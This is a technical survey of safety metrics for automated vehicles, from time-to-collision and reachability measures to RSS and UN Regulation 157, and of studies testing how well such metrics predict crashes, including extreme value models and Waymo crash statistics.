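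A TTR of 1.68 seconds does not include reaction time, so a driver who needs a second to react has only 0.68 seconds to notice the obstacle. The figure also holds only if the neighbouring lane stays free. If a motorcyclist pulls alongside after 1.3 seconds, it is already too late to brake, and a driver who had nearly 0.4 seconds left can no longer avoid a crash. A cautious system should therefore track the last moment to brake as well as the TTR.

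The list of manoeuvres can also be too short. If a driver could still escape onto the verge but the list omits that option, the TTR understates the time left. The TTR is therefore a poor basis for concluding that no escape is possible.

When one car follows another at the same speed, the TTC is infinite, however small the gap. The *worst-time-to-collision* is the time until the earliest collision on any trajectories the two vehicles could follow. If the cars are 10 metres apart, and the leader brakes at 8 m/s² while the follower accelerates at 3 m/s², they collide after about 1.35 seconds. This measure gives a lower limit on the time left, but it is a poor forecast because few drivers accelerate into a braking car.

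At junctions, analysts often use *post-encroachment time*, the time between one road user leaving a shared patch of road and the next one entering it. If a cyclist clears the patch at 10.0 seconds and a car enters it at 10.8, the post-encroachment time is 0.8 seconds. Analysts don't need to predict anything to calculate it, but they can do so only after the danger has passed.

A whole journey produces thousands of TTC readings, which analysts have to condense. One measure, *time exposed TTC*, adds up the time a driver spends below a threshold. Another, *time integrated TTC*, also counts how far below the threshold the driver was. If two drivers each spend three seconds below a threshold of 2 seconds, one with a TTC of 1.9 seconds and the other with a TTC of 0.5 seconds, their time exposed TTC is the same, 3 seconds. Their time integrated TTC is 0.3 for the first driver and 4.5 for the second.

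### Counting combinations of movements

TTR covers the manoeuvres of one car. The Instantaneous Safety Metric, developed by researchers at NHTSA and the Transportation Research Center in Ohio, also covers what other drivers might do. *Instantaneous Safety Metric* (Barickman, Every and colleagues, 2019) describes it as measuring both how a situation turned out and how probable a collision would have been if people had acted differently.

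In *A Novel Method to Evaluate the Safety of Highly Automated Vehicles*, Every, Barickman and colleagues project each vehicle's possible positions a short time ahead and record the results in a matrix. Each column is a manoeuvre by the car under test, and each row is a manoeuvre by another vehicle. A cell is true if the two vehicles would overlap at any of the moments considered. They treat a stationary obstacle as a vehicle with only one row.

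Such a matrix might look like this when the car is within 30 metres of the obstacle and a van is driving level with the car in the next lane. The obstacle's row is already merged with the van's.

| | Car holds its course | Car brakes | Car swerves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Van holds its course | Crash | Clear | Crash |
| Van brakes | Crash | Clear | Crash |
| Van moves into the car's lane | Crash | Crash | Crash |

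Every and colleagues call an interaction *possible* if at least one cell in the matrix is a crash, *critical* if every cell in a row is, and *imminent* if every cell in the matrix is. This interaction is critical because the van's driver has a move that leads to a crash whatever the car does. Without the van, only one of the car's three manoeuvres would end in a crash.

Seven crashes in nine combinations overstates the danger, because van drivers rarely swerve into a car beside them. Every and colleagues therefore planned to weight the rows by how likely drivers are to choose each manoeuvre. If one van driver in 10,000 would move over at this point, the collision probability is 0.01%, assuming that the car always makes the right choice when it has one, and brakes in the other two rows. Any count of options also depends on how finely the analyst divides the manoeuvres.

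Every and colleagues proposed scoring situations that still have a way out by the share of available grip that the gentlest escape would use. From 50 metres, the car in the example can stop with 50% of its braking or get past the obstacle with 11% of its sideways grip, so the score is 0.11. From 30 metres, the figures are 83% and 30%. If the next lane is full, only the braking figures count. The TTC doesn't measure how severe the escape would be. The score may be more meaningful for passengers, since they would feel the difference between a gentle escape and a severe one.

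The matrix grows quickly with traffic because it has a row for every combination of the other vehicles' manoeuvres. With 100 manoeuvres per vehicle, three other vehicles produce a million rows.

### A game against one other driver

Weng, Rao and colleagues (2020), in *Model Predictive Instantaneous Safety Metric for Evaluation of Automated Driving Systems*, replaced the count with a worst case. For each other road user $i$, and for each moment $n$ steps ahead, their measure (MPrISM) solves

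$$h_i^*(n) = \min_{u_i}\; \max_{u_0}\; \big\lVert x_i(t+n\Delta) - x_0(t+n\Delta) \big\rVert$$

Here $x_0$ and $x_i$ are the positions of the car under test and the other road user, $u_0$ and $u_i$ are their control inputs, and $\Delta$ is the length of a step. The other road user tries to make the distance between them as small as possible, while the car tries to keep it large. The score is the first moment the distance falls to a chosen limit, so it is a worst-case version of the TTC. Weng and colleagues set the limit at 2 metres, with steps of 0.1 seconds and a look-ahead of one second.

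NHTSA's summary of the method lists one major assumption, which is that only one other vehicle is uncooperative and all the others help to avoid a collision. Without it, a car surrounded by traffic would nearly always count as unsafe, because four hostile drivers around it could force a collision. Weng and colleagues tested 2,079 arrangements of a car boxed in by four others and found 571 of them unsafe. When the car matched the speed and heading of its neighbours, it was safe in every position tested.

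The formula also gives the car two advantages that a real driver would not have. Because the maximum is inside the minimum, the car chooses its best response to an attack that it already knows in full. The strict version of the viability kernel does not allow this foresight. In addition, the formula optimises each moment separately, so the car may rely on one response to be clear after 0.5 seconds and a different one to be clear after 0.8 seconds. The boat drifting towards the rapids passed a test of this kind even though it was doomed.

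These two weaknesses probably matter little over a single second, but a one-second look-ahead can miss a crash that is already certain. A car doing 20 metres per second, 20 metres from a wall and with no room to steer, passes the test because it is still 4 metres from the wall after a second of full braking.

The track tests show the same limitation. In one test, the car ahead steers aside and reveals a stopped vehicle. One of the two production cars tested this way crashed, and its MPrISM score first indicated danger 0.23 seconds before impact, too late for any driver to react. However, Weng and colleagues propose the measure for scoring automated vehicles, and it can distinguish their driving styles even when none of them crash. In 12,000 seconds of simulated driving, neither of two driving programs hit anything, but the more aggressive one spent 112 seconds in unsafe states and the other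 spent 96.

### How much road is left

Room can be measured more directly, as the part of the road that a car can reach without a collision. Klischat and Althoff call this the *drivable area*. Söntges and Althoff, in *Computing the Drivable Area of Autonomous Road Vehicles in Dynamic Road Scenes*, treat the car as a point with limited speed and acceleration. They compute the positions and speeds it could reach one time step later, remove the positions that other road users will occupy, and repeat. They also remove many combinations of position and speed from which the car can no longer avoid a collision.

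In the running example, assume that the next lane is full and the driver doesn't accelerate. As before, the car can be anywhere from 24 to 40 metres further on after two seconds. Beyond 37.75 metres it can no longer stop before the obstacle, so the usable stretch of lane is 13.75 metres long. The same calculation from shorter distances gives:

| Distance to the obstacle | TTC | Last moment to brake | Usable stretch after two seconds |
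|---|---|---|---|
| 50 m | 2.5 s | 1.25 s | 13.75 m |
| 40 m | 2.0 s | 0.75 s | 9.75 m |
| 30 m | 1.5 s | 0.25 s | 3.75 m |
| 25 m | 1.25 s | now | 0 m |

While the TTC falls by half, the usable stretch disappears altogether.

Söntges and Althoff deliberately overestimate the area. They model the car as a point that can change direction more freely than a real car, and they shrink the car's body to the largest circle that fits inside it. If the calculation still finds no area, no evasive manoeuvre exists, provided that the prediction of the other traffic is right. A TTR based on a finite list of manoeuvres can't establish that no escape exists. When none does, an emergency system can brake to soften the impact without taking an escape away from the driver. But some remaining area doesn't prove that the driver can escape, because a real car may be unable to follow the point's path.

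A small drivable area may be perfectly normal in a narrow street. The Safety-Threat Indicator (STI) allows for this by measuring how much of the available room other road users take away. Cui, Jha and colleagues, in *iPrism*, define the score of road user $i$ as

$$\mathrm{STI}^{(i)} = \frac{|T^{/i}| - |T|}{|T^{\varnothing}|}$$

where $|T|$ is the volume of the car's escape routes, $|T^{/i}|$ is the volume if road user $i$ were not there, and $|T^{\varnothing}|$ is the volume on an empty road. If the volume is 100 on an empty road, 40 in the actual traffic and 70 without a certain van, the van scores 0.3. The combined score for all road users is the total loss, here 0.6.

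In the Argoverse set of real recordings, one of the highest scores, 0.69, belonged to an oversized vehicle that stuck out of the neighbouring lane. Its driver had no intention of moving over, and its path never crossed the car's, so a time-to-collision (TTC) calculation would have left it out. Individual scores can also be too low when two lorries block the same gap. Removing either one leaves the gap blocked, so each may score close to zero while their combined score is high.

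Cui and colleagues tested the indicator in 4,810 simulated scenarios based on five common types of American crash. An existing driving program crashed in 1,577 of them. For each crash, the researchers compared how long the STI and the TTC had continuously indicated some risk leading up to it. They also trained a controller that could override the driving program, and rewarded it for keeping the combined STI low.

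| Type of scenario | Warning time, TTC | Warning time, STI | Crashes prevented, TTC-based braking | Crashes prevented, controller trained with STI | Crashes prevented, same controller trained without STI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car from behind overtakes and cuts in | 0 s | 2.94 s | 0% | 49% | 1% |
| Car ahead cuts in | 0 s | 8.37 s | 0% | 98% | 2% |
| Car ahead slows down | 3.30 s | 2.22 s | 92% | 87% | 86% |
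| Car behind fails to stop | 0.02 s | 1.23 s | – | 37% | – |

The fifth type, in which two other cars collide ahead, had no crashes to prevent. The controller in the last row of the table could accelerate as well as brake.

The warning times look better than they are. Any score above zero counted as a warning, with no penalty for false alarms. In the Argoverse recordings, which contain mostly uneventful driving, the median combined score was 0.09, so an alarm with that threshold would sound at least half the time. Cui and colleagues also calculated the warning times from the paths that the other vehicles later took, information that a car on the road can't have.

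The crash figures are stronger evidence. The controller drove using only camera images, and without the STI in its training it prevented almost no crashes in the two cut-in scenarios. When a car slowed down directly ahead, the STI added almost nothing, and ordinary TTC-based braking did slightly better. This makes sense because TTC was designed for one car following another.

It is less clear how far the results carry over to real roads, because the controller was trained on one scenario of each type and tested on variations of the same type. *Watch Out for the Safety-Threatening Actors* (Jha, Cui and colleagues, 2022) used an earlier version of the indicator, which counts reachable squares on a grid. Its controller reduced crashes in 1,000 cut-ins from 565 to 128, a much larger improvement than the 49% for the same kind of cut-in two years later. Both versions weight all escape routes equally,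 so a unit of room counts the same in a wide empty lane as in a gap between two lorries. Calculating the STI took 0.61 seconds on average, too long for a planner that makes a new decision every 0.1 to 0.3 seconds, although the trained controller doesn't need to calculate it.

### Safe distance as a duty

Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) adds what drivers ought to do to what their vehicles can do. Shai Shalev-Shwartz and two colleagues at Mobileye, a maker of driver assistance systems, proposed it in 2017. Its best-known rule sets the minimum distance to a vehicle in front:

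$$d_{\min} = \left[\, v_r\rho + \tfrac{1}{2}a\rho^2 + \frac{(v_r+a\rho)^2}{2b_{\min}} - \frac{v_f^2}{2b_{\max}} \,\right]_+$$

The rear car travels at $v_r$ and the front car at $v_f$. During its response time $\rho$, the rear car may still accelerate at up to $a$. After that it brakes at $b_{\min}$ or harder, while the front car brakes no harder than $b_{\max}$. The plus sign means that a negative result counts as zero.

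Suppose both cars travel at 20 metres per second, with a response time of one second, an acceleration of 2 metres per second squared and braking of 8 metres per second squared for both. The minimum distance is 26.25 metres. If the rear car only has to brake at 4, perhaps to spare its passengers or the driver behind, the minimum distance rises to 56.5 metres. For a stationary obstacle and braking at 8, the rule requires 51.25 metres. The car in the running example is 50 metres from the obstacle, so it is already breaking the rule, even though its driver has another 1.68 seconds to react.

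The constants in the formula amount to an agreement between drivers. The driver behind must respond within $\rho$ and then brake at $b_{\min}$ or harder, while the driver in front may brake suddenly but no harder than $b_{\max}$. If the front car exceeds that limit, for example by hitting a wall and stopping within a metre, the formula no longer guarantees that the car behind can stop in time. A driver who cuts in and leaves too small a gap is responsible for the danger. Jha and colleagues describe RSS as a duty-of-care approach, which assumes that everyone follows the rules of the road and helps identify who is to blame if something goes wrong. Da (2022), in *Comprehensive Reactive Safety*, points out that planners relying on such assumptions can guarantee that their car won't be at fault in a collision, but can't guarantee that no collision will happen.

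Lawmakers need a threshold that an inspector can check. Westhofen and colleagues note that several countries use *time headway* in their recommendations to drivers and as a threshold for fines. Time headway is the time a car needs to reach the current position of the car in front, so at 20 metres per second, a headway of two seconds is a gap of 40 metres.

UN Regulation No. 157 covers automated lane keeping systems, which drive a car within its motorway lane while the driver does something else. If a slower vehicle cuts in, the system must avoid a collision whenever

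$$\mathrm{TTC} > \frac{v_{\text{rel}}}{2 \times 6} + 0.35$$

where $v_{\text{rel}}$ is the difference in speed in metres per second and the result is in seconds. The duty applies only if the other vehicle keeps its speed and its sideways movement has been visible for at least 0.72 seconds beforehand.

The rule uses the TTC to set a limit based on the last moment to brake. The first term on the right is the smallest TTC at which braking at 6 metres per second squared can still avoid a collision, so the duty applies when more than 0.35 seconds remain before that braking has to start. With a speed difference of 10 metres per second, the threshold is 1.18 seconds, or about 12 metres. At 20 metres per second, it is 2.02 seconds, or about 40 metres. At that higher speed difference, a car that can brake at 8 metres per second squared on a dry road, with the same 0.35 seconds to respond, could avoid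 the collision from 32 metres. The rule therefore doesn't require this car to avoid a crash when the distance is between 32 and 40 metres, even though it could.

The regulation covers one kind of system. The UN's forum for vehicle regulations has been drafting rules for automated driving in general, and it set June 2026 as the date for adopting them. The drafts rely mainly on audits, tests, reports from vehicles in use and a *safety case*, in which the manufacturer argues from evidence that the system is safe. Measures such as TTR or RSS can serve as evidence in a safety case, but someone still has to argue that they are the right measures to use.

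### Planning for several futures

A car that kept out of every place another vehicle might reach would often get stuck. Da gives the example of an automated car trying to overtake a slow vehicle in the next lane. Within a few seconds the slow vehicle could be in either lane, so its reachable set covers both, and the automated car has to stay behind it. A human driver knows that the vehicle can't fill both lanes at once and overtakes in whichever one it leaves free.

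Da's planner therefore prepares a strategy with a separate path for each possible future. Each path only has to avoid collisions in its own future, but two paths must stay identical until the car has had time to find out which future it is in. If the slow vehicle might start to move over after one second and the sensors need half a second to detect this, the paths can't separate before 1.5 seconds. Da proves that such a strategy avoids collisions as long as the actual future is one the planner considered. The strategy also depends on the sensors. If they fail partway through, the car has to fall back on a path that is safe in every future, if there is one.

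Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Contingency Planning for Safety-Critical Autonomous Vehicles*, divide planners into reactive ones, which switch to a fallback after something goes wrong, and proactive ones, which prepare for it beforehand. A reactive planner fails if a crash is already inevitable when the trouble starts. For example, if a parked van hides a pedestrian crossing, a pedestrian might step out 20 metres ahead of a car travelling at 20 metres per second. The car needs 25 metres to stop, so no fallback will help. A proactive planner would slow the car to 15 metres per second before it reaches that point. The car could then stop in about 14 metres, which leaves 0.4 seconds to react before braking.

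Zheng and colleagues recommend combining the proactive planner with the reactive system. The planner plans a limited time ahead, and each of its branches has to end in a state from which the reactive system can keep the car safe indefinitely. This is one way to avoid the problem with a short horizon, where the car 20 metres from a wall passed a one-second test.

Other planners use the remaining room or manoeuvres to narrow the search. The planner in *Real-Time Capable Decision Making for Autonomous Driving Using Reachable Sets* (Kochdumper and Bak, 2023) calculates the drivable area lane by lane to find every corridor that leads to the destination, then chooses a corridor with few lane changes and a speed close to the desired one. It does not favour wider corridors, so it may pick one that is only just passable. In *Learning to Drive Safely with Hybrid Options* (De Cooman and Suykens, 2025),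 a program learns to drive on motorways by choosing from a list of ready-made manoeuvres with built-in safety limits. The list changes with the situation and leaves out any manoeuvre that can't start safely. The program did best when it could choose its speed and its lane changes separately, as a human driver does.

Pedestrians are harder to plan for because they can stop or turn almost instantly. Someone standing 3 metres from the lane and 50 metres ahead of the car has an infinite TTC, but at a fast walk of 2.8 metres per second could be in the lane after 1.1 seconds, well before the car arrives. *Scenario-Independent Criticality Assessment and Prediction for Vulnerable Road Users in Autonomous Driving* (Gamerdinger, Schwarzenberger and colleagues, 2026) therefore draws a roughly circular area around each pedestrian, shifted slightly forwards because people seldom turn back. It counts a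 pedestrian as critical if this area overlaps with the area the car could reach, or if the pedestrian is on the road ahead within twice the braking distance.

They compared this measure with older ones on a large set of simulated accidents:

| Measure | Share of critical pedestrians found | Share of alarms that were correct |
|---|---|---|
| TTC | 3% | 99% |
| RSS | 28% | 61% |
| New pedestrian measure | 45% | 96% |

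No standard definition of a critical pedestrian exists, so Gamerdinger and colleagues had to create their own labels. One of their two methods calculated where each pedestrian could walk and checked whether that area overlapped the car's path. A measure based on the same idea probably has an advantage when tested against these labels, but it still missed more than half of the critical pedestrians.

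## Do the vehicle measures predict crashes?

The comparison of pedestrian measures relied on the researchers' own judgments of which pedestrians were in danger. Crashes provide a check that doesn't depend on those judgments, but "predicting crashes" can mean several things. A driver needs a warning before a crash becomes unavoidable. A road authority that can afford to rebuild only one junction needs a measure that ranks junctions as the crash records would. A company that wants to know how many people its cars will injure next year needs a rate. A measure that is twice as high as it should be on every road still ranks the roads correctly but gives double the true rate, so it can succeed at one of these tasks and fail at another.

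### Warning before it is too late

*Evaluation of automated driving system safety metrics with logged vehicle trajectory data* (Yan, Feng and colleagues, 2024) presents a way to determine when a crash became unavoidable, without relying on expert opinion. The method uses a recording of where every other vehicle went during a trip. For each tenth of a second, a computer searches for a combination of braking, accelerating and steering, within the grip of the tyres, that would have kept the car clear of those vehicles for the next two seconds. If there is none, the crash was already unavoidable. A good measure should have indicated danger by then, although it had to be calculated from predicted paths rather than recorded ones.

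This test used 5,050 simulated trips of 400 metres on a three-lane motorway, 50 of which ended in a crash. A learned driving program controlled the test car, and the cars around it followed a model of real traffic. The measures compared were time-to-collision (TTC), the worst-case measure MPrISM, and a metric from the PEGASUS research project. The PEGASUS metric computes the car's best escape, assuming that other vehicles hold their speed and direction, and raises an alarm if that escape requires very hard braking or steering.

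MPrISM caught the largest share of the dangerous moments, but more of its alarms were false. The PEGASUS metric was generally more precise than MPrISM, and it caught more dangers than TTC at a similar precision. All three caught fewer when the alarm had to come half a second or a full second before the point of no return. Four trips show where the errors came from:

| Situation | Outcome | Error | Assumption behind it |
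|---|---|---|---|
| The test car overtakes a car in the next lane | No crash | False alarm from MPrISM | The other driver will swerve into the test car |
| Another car cuts in | Crash | TTC and PEGASUS miss it | TTC: only a car in the same lane matters. PEGASUS: the other car will hold its course |
| Both cars move into the same lane | Crash | All three miss it | As above for TTC and PEGASUS. MPrISM: a car is a circle |
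| Another car moves into the lane beside the test car | No crash | False alarm from MPrISM | The other driver will keep steering towards the test car |

The circle causes both false alarms and missed crashes. In this comparison, MPrISM predicted a collision when the centres of two cars came within 4 metres of each other. The simulated cars were 5 metres long and the lanes 4 metres wide. Two cars side by side in the middle of their lanes are therefore right at the limit, while two cars touching nose to tail have their centres 5 metres apart and don't count as colliding. With a 2-metre limit, MPrISM gave fewer false alarms but missed more crashes.

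Yan and colleagues also tried the method on a real crash at a roundabout in Ann Arbor, Michigan, where a driver failed to give way. MPrISM gave a warning 0.7 seconds before the crash became unavoidable, and the PEGASUS metric did so 0.5 seconds before. TTC gave no useful warning because the other car was never directly ahead.

The test slightly favors the measures because it can place the point of no return too late, which gives extra time for a warning. At high speed, a two-second search can miss a crash that is already certain, as can MPrISM's one-second look-ahead. The basic search also allows escape paths that leave the road.

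However, the test counts every alarm on a trip without a crash as false. Some of these alarms may have signaled real danger, with a crash avoided only because someone braked in time, but Yan and colleagues saw no objective way to identify such near misses.

The simulated trips also contain far more crashes than real traffic, about one every 40 kilometres. In this data set, a measure that raised an alarm on 90% of the trips that end in a crash and on 1% of the others would give 45 correct alarms and 50 false ones. If only one trip in 100,000 ended in a crash, the same measure would raise about 1,100 false alarms for every correct one. The share of alarms that are correct therefore can't carry over from such a simulation to the road, although the share of crashes caught can.

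### The same test on recorded crashes

In *Comparison-Based Ordinal Learning for Proactive Driving Risk Assessment*, Li, Zhong and colleagues (2026) ran a similar comparison on real crashes and near-crashes. Their main source was the 100-Car study, which recorded about 2 million miles of everyday driving in 100 American cars. They extracted 180 dangerous sequences and 129 safe ones, then repeated the test on crashes from SHRP2, a much larger study of the same kind.

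The measures included a two-dimensional TTC, which also covers sideways movement. *Time advantage* is the time that would separate two road users at the point where their paths cross, and the *emergency index* is based on how hard a driver would have to brake. GSSM, a statistical measure, learns how much space drivers normally leave in a given situation and flags unusually small gaps. Li, Zhong and colleagues added a neural network trained on pairs of moments to identify the more dangerous one, for example the one closer to the impact.

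The precision columns give the share of alarms that were correct when the measure had to catch at least 90% of the dangerous sequences. The warning times are averages at the threshold that gave the longest warning while at least 90% of alarms were correct.

| Measure | Precision, 100-Car | Precision, SHRP2 | Warning time, 100-Car | Warning time, SHRP2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-dimensional TTC | 65% | 0% | 3.29 s | 1.83 s |
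| Time advantage | 98% | 76% | 2.94 s | 0.75 s |
| Emergency index | 97% | 70% | 3.45 s | 2.09 s |
| GSSM | 97% | 94% | 3.49 s | 2.63 s |
| New neural network | 99% | 94% | 4.32 s | 5.96 s |

An alarm that never stopped would have a precision of 58% on the 100-Car sequences, because 180 of the 309 are dangerous. The two-dimensional TTC barely improves on that. Its 0% on SHRP2 presumably means that it stayed infinite in so many crashes that no threshold could catch 90% of them. The other two measures calculated from simple motion did well on the 100-Car data but much worse on SHRP2, so anyone who had tested them only on the 100-Car data would have been far too confident in them.

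The warning times overstate how much the measure would help. They run to the moment of impact, so they include the last second or so, when nobody could have prevented the crash, and the averages leave out every crash that the measure missed. A warning six seconds before impact is also impressive only if the measure gives no warning in busy but harmless traffic. The safe sequences hardly test this, because Li, Zhong and colleagues excluded any with braking above 1.5 metres per second squared.

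Some of TTC's failures are easy to fix. Ordinary TTC can't detect a sideswipe because it measures only movement along the lane. The two-dimensional version can, but it assumes both vehicles point the same way, which is often wrong for a lorry whose trailer swings out behind it. *Two-dimensional time-to-collision measures for articulated vehicles* (Behera, Kharrazi and colleagues, 2025) gives the tractor and the trailer separate headings. In 30 simulated cut-ins, the new measures identified 14 of 15 sideswipes, compared with 7 for the existing version. *From Roadside Sensing to Risk-Informed Safety Control*, a review by Salah, Li and Wang (2026), concludes that no single measure is valid everywhere and recommends matching the measure to the type of conflict.

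### Ranking roads by hard braking

A road authority needs to know which roads are dangerous, preferably before many people have crashed there. A warning half a second before a crash doesn't help with that. In *From Lagging to Leading*, Li, Shahane and colleagues (2026) tested whether hard braking can identify such roads. Hard braking often happens when a driver has few options left, though it doesn't measure how many.

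The braking data came from cars using Google's Android Auto for navigation, and the crash data came from about ten years of police reports in California and Virginia. The data covered about 166,000 stretches of road and 1.7 million crashes. In one month, drivers braked hard on 18 times as many stretches as had reported crashes, so the braking data can provide some information about roads with no reported crashes yet.

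The statistical model expects more crashes on longer and busier roads and then adjusts for their other features:

$$\text{expected crashes} = V \times L \times m \times e^{\beta_0 + \beta_1 \log h + \dots}$$

$V$ is the traffic volume, $L$ the length of the stretch, $m$ the number of years and $h$ the number of hard-braking events per mile driven. The remaining terms cover the type of road, the number of lanes, ramps and bends. Crash counts vary more in practice than pure chance would make them, so the model uses a negative binomial distribution, which allows for this extra variation.

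The coefficient $\beta_1$ was positive and statistically significant in both states, at 0.23 in Virginia and 0.02 in California. If the logarithm is natural, a road with ten times as much hard braking has a crash rate about 70% higher in Virginia but only 5% higher in California. With data on 100,000 Californian stretches, even a tiny effect can be statistically significant. In the same model, Californian stretches with a ramp have about 3.5 times the crash rate of those without one.

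On one of the worst stretches, where two busy freeways meet in the San Francisco Bay Area, an on-ramp and an off-ramp lie within 100 metres of each other, and more than 80 crashes happened in ten years. The hard-braking rate was over 70 times the average for Californian freeways, which would have put the stretch in the top 1% of a ranking by hard braking. But under the Californian coefficient, 70 times as much hard braking corresponds to only 9% more crashes, so in the model, most of the danger comes from other things, such as the ramps.

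The braking and crash data also come from different periods, as Li, Shahane and colleagues acknowledge. Recent braking can correlate with crashes from years ago only through things that rarely change, such as the road layout or local driving habits. The study tests whether the two rates rise together, but a road authority with money for 100 repairs would want to know how many of the 100 stretches with the most hard braking are also among the 100 with the most crashes.

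Ranking drivers or vehicles in this way would be a further step. A careful driver may brake hard because of other people's mistakes, and a driver who fails to see a pedestrian doesn't brake. Li, Shahane and colleagues cite an earlier proposal that, for near-crashes to stand in for crashes, the two should have similar causes and strongly correlated frequencies. A comparison between roads tests only the correlation, not whether the causes are similar.

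### From near misses to a crash rate

A good severity ranking doesn't show how many crashes to expect. *Simulating the Unseen* (2025) describes near-miss measures as reliable for ranking relative severity but unreliable for quantifying absolute risk. Many situations with a time to collision (TTC) below 1.5 seconds end safely, and researchers disagree on the value at which danger begins.

With *extreme value theory*, an analyst can estimate a rate without choosing such a value. Hydrologists use each year's highest water level to estimate the height of a flood larger than any yet seen. For traffic, the analyst divides a recording into blocks, such as hours, and keeps the lowest TTC from each. The analyst puts a minus sign in front of each TTC so that worse events have larger values. A TTC of 2 seconds becomes −2, and contact is at 0. The analyst then fits a curve to these values and calculates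 how much of the area under it lies beyond 0, which is possible even if the recording contains no crash.

The simplest such curve is the Gumbel distribution. It has a location $\mu$, near which the worst values of most blocks lie, and a scale $\sigma$, which describes how widely they spread. The chance of a crash in one block is

$$P = 1 - \exp\left(-e^{\mu/\sigma}\right)$$

With a location of −2 seconds and a scale of 0.3 seconds, the probability of a crash in a block is about 0.13%, or one crash in every 790 blocks. Raising the scale to 0.4 seconds makes the probability about five times as high, at 0.67%, or one crash in every 150 blocks.

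The two curves look almost the same in ordinary traffic. In half of all blocks, the lowest TTC is below 1.89 seconds on the first curve and below 1.85 on the second. They separate only in the rarest events. The worst block in a hundred has a TTC of about 0.62 seconds on the first and 0.16 on the second. With 100 blocks of data and a true scale of 0.3, the 95% confidence interval for the scale runs from about 0.25 to 0.35. That uncertainty alone means the estimated crash chance could be anywhere from 0.04% to 0.31%.

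*Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues, 2025) reviews more encouraging work by Åsljung and others, who applied the method to everyday driving. The estimated crash rates agreed with traffic statistics and needed much less driving than a test that waits for crashes. But they depended strongly on the choice of near-miss measure, so two teams with the same recordings could arrive at quite different rates.

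### Five junctions in Leeds

In *Improving Crash Frequency Prediction from Simulated Traffic Conflicts Using Machine Learning-Based Microsimulation*, Liu, Prato and Markkula (2026) checked such predictions against police records. They simulated an hour of traffic five times at each of five junctions with traffic lights in Leeds, and fitted a curve to the near misses. One set of simulations used a standard rule-based driver model with default settings, and the other used a neural network trained on over 1,000 hours of real traffic from 19 countries. Neither model used data on how people drive at those junctions, because the method is meant for assessing junctions before they are built.

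The rule-based model gave no usable predictions. With the neural network, fitting a curve to each run and averaging the results gave predictions within the 95% confidence interval of the actual crash rate at all five junctions. Pooling the near misses from the five runs before fitting gave predictions within the interval at only three junctions, although the average error was slightly smaller.

One of the two misses occurred because the fitted curve stopped short of a collision. This version of the method uses only near misses beyond a threshold $u$ and fits a curve to them with a scale $\sigma$ and a shape $\xi$. When $\xi$ is negative, the curve stops at $u - \sigma/\xi$. At this junction $u$ was −1.5, $\sigma$ was 0.42 and $\xi$ was −0.33, so the curve ends at about −0.23. According to this model, no two cars there can come within 0.23 seconds of a collision, so it predicts zero crashes,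 but the police had recorded two in three years.

The five hits are also weaker evidence than they seem. The junctions had only 17 crashes in total over three years, so the confidence intervals are wide. Guessing 1.2 crashes a year at every junction would also have fallen within all five intervals, with an average error of 0.65 crashes a year, compared with 0.61 for the simulation. That guess depends on the crash records, which the simulation did not use. But the simulation treated every hour of the year as a weekday rush hour, which should make its predictions too high unless another error cancels this out.

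The neural network also produced crashes. Extrapolated to a year, these came to zero at three junctions, 1,752 at another and 47,304 at the last, where the police record about three. The training data contained many near misses but hardly any crashes, and only the network's near misses were realistic enough to be useful.

Other researchers use the sensors of automated vehicles to record real near misses. *Real-time risk estimation for active road safety* (2024) applied extreme value models to sensor data from Waymo's cars. Anis, Zhou and Lord (2025), in *Learning from geometry-aware near misses to real-time COR*, used recordings from 28 sites along Biscayne Boulevard in Miami and included near misses with kerbs as well as other vehicles. Their model lets the curve vary with speed, distance and braking, and combines information across sites to help with estimates for those with little data.

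The Miami model scored 0.89 for conflicts between vehicles on open stretches and 0.82 at junctions, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. For conflicts with kerbs, it scored 0.79 and 0.75. Anis and colleagues define crash risk as the probability that the TTC falls below a critical value, so a high score shows that the model can recognise severe near misses. This is weaker evidence that it can predict crashes than the comparison with police records in Leeds.

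### What driverless fleets have recorded

Waymo's driverless fleet, the largest, has driven enough miles that some of its crash rates can be measured directly instead of estimated. Over roughly the first 270 million driverless miles, its cars had 841 fewer injury crashes than the benchmark for human drivers, a reduction of 82%. This implies about 185 injury crashes instead of 1,026, or 0.7 per million miles instead of 3.8. With 185 crashes, chance alone makes the rate uncertain by roughly 15% either way, far less than the eightfold range from 100 blocks of near misses.

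More serious crashes are much rarer. Alvarez (2026), in *Waymo achieves 94% fewer serious-injury crashes than humans over 220 million miles*, gives the counts up to March 2026, from which the totals follow:

| Type of crash | Fewer than the benchmark | Reduction | Implied human total | Implied Waymo total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 707 | 82% | 862 | 155 |
| Airbag deployed | 306 | 82% | 373 | 67 |
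| Serious injury or worse | 45 | 94% | 48 | 3 |

Three crashes are very few, but they are enough to rule out a crash rate as high as that of ordinary human drivers. With three observed, the long-run average could plausibly be anywhere from 0.6 to 8.8, a reduction of 82% to 99%. By the end of June, Waymo put the reduction at 95%.

The comparison depends on the benchmark. Waymo compares its cars with human drivers in the same areas over the same period and counts every crash regardless of fault. Analysts quoted in Quartz (2026) point out, among other reservations, that the cars drive only on urban roads the company has mapped in advance. So the figures don't show how the same software would perform on a country road in fog.

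In an earlier analysis of 56.7 million miles, Waymo found 96% fewer injury crashes at junctions and 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians. These situations are the hardest for near-miss measures. Ordinary TTC often stays infinite in both, so a safety assessment based on it could have missed some of the largest improvements.

Near-miss measures are still useful for questions that a crash record can't answer in time, such as whether last week's software update made the cars less safe. A start-up with ten cars may drive for years before it has enough crashes to count.

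### From human drivers to machines

Most of the evidence linking near misses to crashes comes from human drivers. How well it applies to machines depends on the measure. The point when a crash becomes unavoidable depends on speed, distance and grip, so it is the same whether a human or a machine is driving. A time-to-collision (TTC) threshold, however, implicitly assumes a particular reaction time.

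Suppose a car is travelling at 20 metres per second, 40 metres from an obstacle, with the next lane full. Its TTC is 2 seconds. A person who takes a second to react and then brakes at 8 metres per second squared hits the obstacle at about 9 metres per second (32 km/h). A machine that reacts in 0.2 seconds and brakes equally hard stops 11 metres short of it. An analyst who learns from human drivers how often a TTC of 2 seconds leads to a crash, and applies that rate to the machine, will overestimate the machine's risk.

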